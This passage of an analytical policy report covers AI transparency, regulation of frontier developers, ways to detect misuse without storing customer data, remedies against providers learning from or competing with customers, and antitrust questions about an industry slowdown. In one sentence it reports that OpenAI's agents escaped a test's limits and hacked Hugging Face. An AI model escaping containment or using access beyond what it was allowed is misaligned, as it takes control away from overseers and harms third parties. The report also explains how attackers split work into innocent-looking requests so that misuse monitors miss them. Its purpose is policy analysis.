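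Byrne's argument is stronger. If the redacted methods would help rivals build powerful models sooner, publishing them could make everyone less safe, so Anthropic has more than a commercial reason to withhold them. But letting a committee read them in private would not help rivals unless the committee leaked them. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would replace a request with a legal order.

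Britain has no general law that makes developers submit their models for testing. In December the government said that its AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release, and that the prime minister wants international agreement on four "guardrails" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*, a written parliamentary question and answer). But in September Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). In a letter that month, the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face.

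The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training material. The official template for that summary asks whether they trained on users' interactions, so a bank can learn whether a provider trains on usage data, but not whose data it used or how much the data helped. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, examining the models themselves and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

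The United States relies more on state law and on pledges. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Neither the California law nor the accord gives an outside body both METR's access and a bank supervisor's right to stay.

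### Detecting misuse without keeping customers' work

A provider that stores nothing, as a bank may want, will find it harder to catch criminals. Suppose an attacker divides a break-in into 20 innocent-looking requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary programmer to send. If one user in a million is an attacker, a single request raises the odds to two in a million, which is too low to justify action. All 20 together multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so an attack becomes about as likely as not. Real requests are not independent, so the evidence would build more slowly. But if the provider's software keeps no record of a request after answering it, it can't combine the evidence at all.

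This is why Anthropic began storing traffic from its most capable models, and why many customers objected. The compromises differ in who holds the data and what others can check.

| Method | Who holds the stored data | What an outsider can check | What still takes trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's storage with restricted access | The provider | The log of who opened a conversation, if the provider shows it | That the log is complete and no other copy exists |
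| Customer-held storage | The customer | When someone used the customer's keys, and what warnings arrived | What the provider's software keeps or sends back while it scans |
| Sealed hardware | Whoever runs the machine, in a form they cannot read | Which program processed the data | The program's design and the chip's maker |

Customer-held storage, which both OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to offer, works well when the customer is honest. If a thief takes over a bank analyst's account, the bank's security staff get the warning. But criminals who set up a company to buy access would receive the warnings about themselves. OpenAI's planned system partly deals with this by telling OpenAI the type and severity of a problem, and either provider can vet customers first. Neither design would easily catch an attack spread over several customers' accounts, and no provider can see requests that go to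 its competitors.

Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program running inside it. If the provider publishes the program, an outside expert can inspect it, and the bank can confirm that the fingerprint matches the published version before sending anything. In principle, a provider could run its misuse detector this way, with the detector storing a month of requests and releasing only warnings. The signature proves only which program ran, so the bank would still need someone competent to check the program for leaks.

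*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses sealed hardware to protect expertise. A bank, for example, would use its analysts' corrections to train an "adapter", a small set of extra weights, on its own machines. It would then load the adapter into a sealed area that only the bank controlled, and the provider's model would call on it when needed. The bank could license or destroy the adapter, which it could not do with corrections that a provider had already trained into a shared model.

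In tests on three standard language tasks, the system was as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning and 8 to 12 times faster than methods that relied on sealed processors for the heavy computation. But the two models tested had only about a billion parameters or fewer. The main model also runs outside the sealed area, where its operator could read the bank's prompts, so the method protects what the bank has already learned better than it protects new questions about borrowers.

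### Remedies and the routes they would close

Technical protection works only if a provider offers it and a customer chooses it. The table lists what each of the main legal remedies would stop and whether there is good evidence of a need to stop it.

| Remedy | What it would stop | Evidence that this matters |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of no-training promises | Secret training on business content | Corrections improve specialised models, but nobody has tested a leading shared model with and without them |
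| Limits on using customers' data to compete | Choosing products from usage statistics, and reusing some deployment byproducts | Amazon entered its sellers' successful markets, but there is no public case of an AI provider using its records this way |
| Neutrality | No learning, only unequal treatment of customers | Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude within a week |
| Data sharing | No learning, but rivals would get the same knowledge | Data helped a small search engine with rare queries, but would barely change Google's market share |
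| Portability and the right to train on outputs | No learning, but customers could leave more easily | Nobody has measured how strongly know-how ties firms to one model |
| Separating models from applications | Learning through the provider's own tools, and using it to enter customers' markets | Developers' own coding agents have grown very fast, for several possible reasons |

### Checking the promise not to train

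An auditor could trace each file a provider used in training back to its source and check that none came from accounts that had refused permission. A bank could run a crude test by putting an invented borrower with odd figures into its prompts and later asking a new model about that borrower. If the model reproduced the figures, the bank would have strong evidence of a breach. The bank would learn little from a negative result, because training on one example among billions may have no detectable effect.

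Both the penalty and the audit have precedents. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had earlier ordered Facebook to hire outside assessors of its privacy controls. The assessors found those controls effective for a period that ended in early 2017, although Facebook had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. Assessors who check that a company has the right procedures may miss what happens in practice. An audit of training files would be more direct, but it would not reveal what engineers remembered from a project or which models a provider had compared on a customer's test questions.

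Dinneen and Vagle predict that providers will change or evade their promises. This suggests that contracts are too weak a protection, and that legislators should write these promises into law while customers still have alternatives. Audits would help enforce such a law but could not replace it.

A law that went further and stopped all providers from learning from customers, even with consent, could protect the leader. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, point out that privacy rules hurt the firm that is behind, because it still has more to learn. In the earlier example with δ = 0.9, a law that froze learning at the start would raise the standalone lead the entrant needs from 0.905 to 4. A rule that lets customers consent and lets a new provider pay them for their data does less damage.

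### Limits on competing with customers

The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a "gatekeeper", a very large platform that the European Commission has designated, from using non-public data that its business users generate on the platform to compete with them. The ban includes aggregated data, so it would cover a count of credit memos, which a contract that only bans training does not. In 2022, before the rule applied, Amazon gave the Commission a similar commitment about independent sellers' data.

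The Act lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. A provider's model would have to qualify under one of these headings before the ban could protect a bank. Proving a breach is the harder problem, because a provider that launches lending software can say, often truthfully, that it read the same market surveys as everyone else. Investigators would need records of which employees had looked at usage statistics before the decision to launch. A ban would probably delay a provider's entry into a market without preventing it, and customers could have to wait longer for a cheaper product.

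Neutrality would do more for companies like Windsurf. Researchers at Vanderbilt University proposed "AI neutrality" in January 2026, drawing on the long-standing rules that required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair terms. A neutrality rule could require a provider to sell a model to the makers of competing applications on the same terms as to its own application teams. Suppose a programming tool sells for $100 a month and uses tokens that cost the provider $20 to produce. If the provider charges a rival tool $90 for those tokens, the rival has $10 left for everything else, while the provider's own tool has $80. Charging both tools $90 wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the provider's tool would be paying its own parent company. A regulator would also have to check whether the provider's tool could cover its costs at the price its rivals pay.

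Providers limit what some customers can do with their strongest models in areas such as cybersecurity. The main objection to a duty to serve everyone is that it could make these safety limits harder to impose. A rule could allow refusals for safety reasons, but a provider that wanted to weaken a competitor could then cite safety as an excuse, and a regulator would need good evidence to tell which refusals were really about safety.

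### Sharing data with rivals

In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some of its data on users' searches and clicks, after ruling that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked not to have to share data during the appeal. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data. The European Commission opened proceedings, also in January 2026, to specify how Google must do this and whether makers of AI chatbots qualify to receive the data.

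An order to share AI usage data would raise a worse privacy problem than an order to share search data. Google can remove rare queries and names before handing over clicks, but the analyst's correction is valuable because of its detail. Sharing it with every provider would reveal the bank's judgement to more companies, so an order meant to help rival providers could harm customers such as the bank. Hagiu and Wright also warn that entrants expecting free data may compete less hard for customers.

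Voluntary sharing might avoid some of these problems. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, look for a contract that rivals would all want to sign. If P(n) is the precision a firm's model reaches with n pieces of data, their contract gives the firm with the most data everyone else's as well. Each smaller firm i receives enough to reach a total Nᵢ that satisfies

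P(Nᵢ) / P(nᵢ) = P(all the data) / P(the largest firm's data)

Every firm's precision therefore rises by the same proportion, and the firms' relative market shares stay the same. A firm also cannot gain by hiding some of its data.

The contract would not help a small provider catch up. Suppose a provider with n corrections has precision P(n) = n / (n + 100), and two providers start with 900 and 100 corrections. The larger provider gets all 1,000, which raises its precision from 0.900 to 0.909, a 1% gain. The smaller one gets only two extra corrections, which raise its precision by the same 1%. If both had started with 500, each would get all 1,000, and its precision would rise by 9%. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, Colin-Mourre and colleagues found that sharing helped most when firms started with similar amounts of data.

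That result suits customers better than providers. Several banks of similar size could pool their corrections to fine-tune an open-weight model. They would lose some advantages over one another, but the providers would not get their knowledge. The theory assumes that all the firms' data come from the same kind of customers and that firms do not compete on price, so it applies better to everyday corrections than to the rare judgement a specialist lender would guard.

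### Portability, training on outputs and separation

Portability rules would let the bank take its instructions, tests, saved memories and correction history to another provider in a usable form. The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud and similar services the right to switch since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A model sold through an API may count as such a service. But the Act protects the old provider's trade secrets, so the bank would probably not receive the weights of a closed model that the provider had fine-tuned for it. Portability rules matter most if customers' own know-how ties them to a provider, because stricter limits on training don't make it easier to take that know-how elsewhere.

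A right to train on outputs would go further by cancelling the clauses that stop customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one. This would address Nadella's complaint that providers learn from the world but forbid others to learn from them. It would also legalise much of the distillation that Anthropic has tried to stop, which could weaken the incentive to invest in better models and help produce copies without the original's safeguards. A narrower right could allow a bank to train models for its own use but not to sell them. That would help firms follow Bridgewater's example without letting rival developers copy the provider's model.

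The most drastic remedy is separation, which would require a provider to choose between selling models and selling applications, or to run the two as separate companies. An American law of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they couldn't favour their own coal over other mines'. Separation would remove the reason a bank's model supplier has to study the lending market. It could also make programming tools worse, because Cursor's five-hour training cycle depends on one company owning both the model and the program in which people correct it. There is little evidence that providers use private usage records to decide which products to build, so the case for separation rests more on their ability to cut off or undercut competing applications. Neutrality rules might address that with fewer drawbacks.

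### Antitrust and the agreement to slow down

Many of these remedies depend on antitrust law, but the same law could prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, argue that the companies illegally agreed to make progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money.

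Much may depend on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. Competitors may reach the same decision separately, and each of these companies could have decided that slowing down was wise. Four rivals endorsing one plan on the same day looks more like coordination, though supporting a proposal does not commit a company to any particular speed. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. On that view, a slowdown imposed by law would be acceptable but a private one would not.

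Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government mediate safety talks between developers, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting.

How much an exemption should cover depends on what the companies want to discuss. Warning each other about a new way to bypass safeguards does not restrict competition, and in 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law. But agreeing on when to train the next model limits what customers can buy, whatever the motive. Companies could also use a waiver for such agreements to hide a deal to keep prices high or hold back a cheaper rival. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argues that AI could "kill us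 all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

The small number of developers strengthens both the safety case for an agreement to slow frontier development and the antitrust case against it. Four companies could reach such an agreement, which thirty might never manage, but their customers would have few alternatives. Government involvement would help with both safety and competition. If a government set the limit on development, gave inspectors the right to see the evidence and published its reasons, the companies would not need a private agreement, and a court could review the decision.
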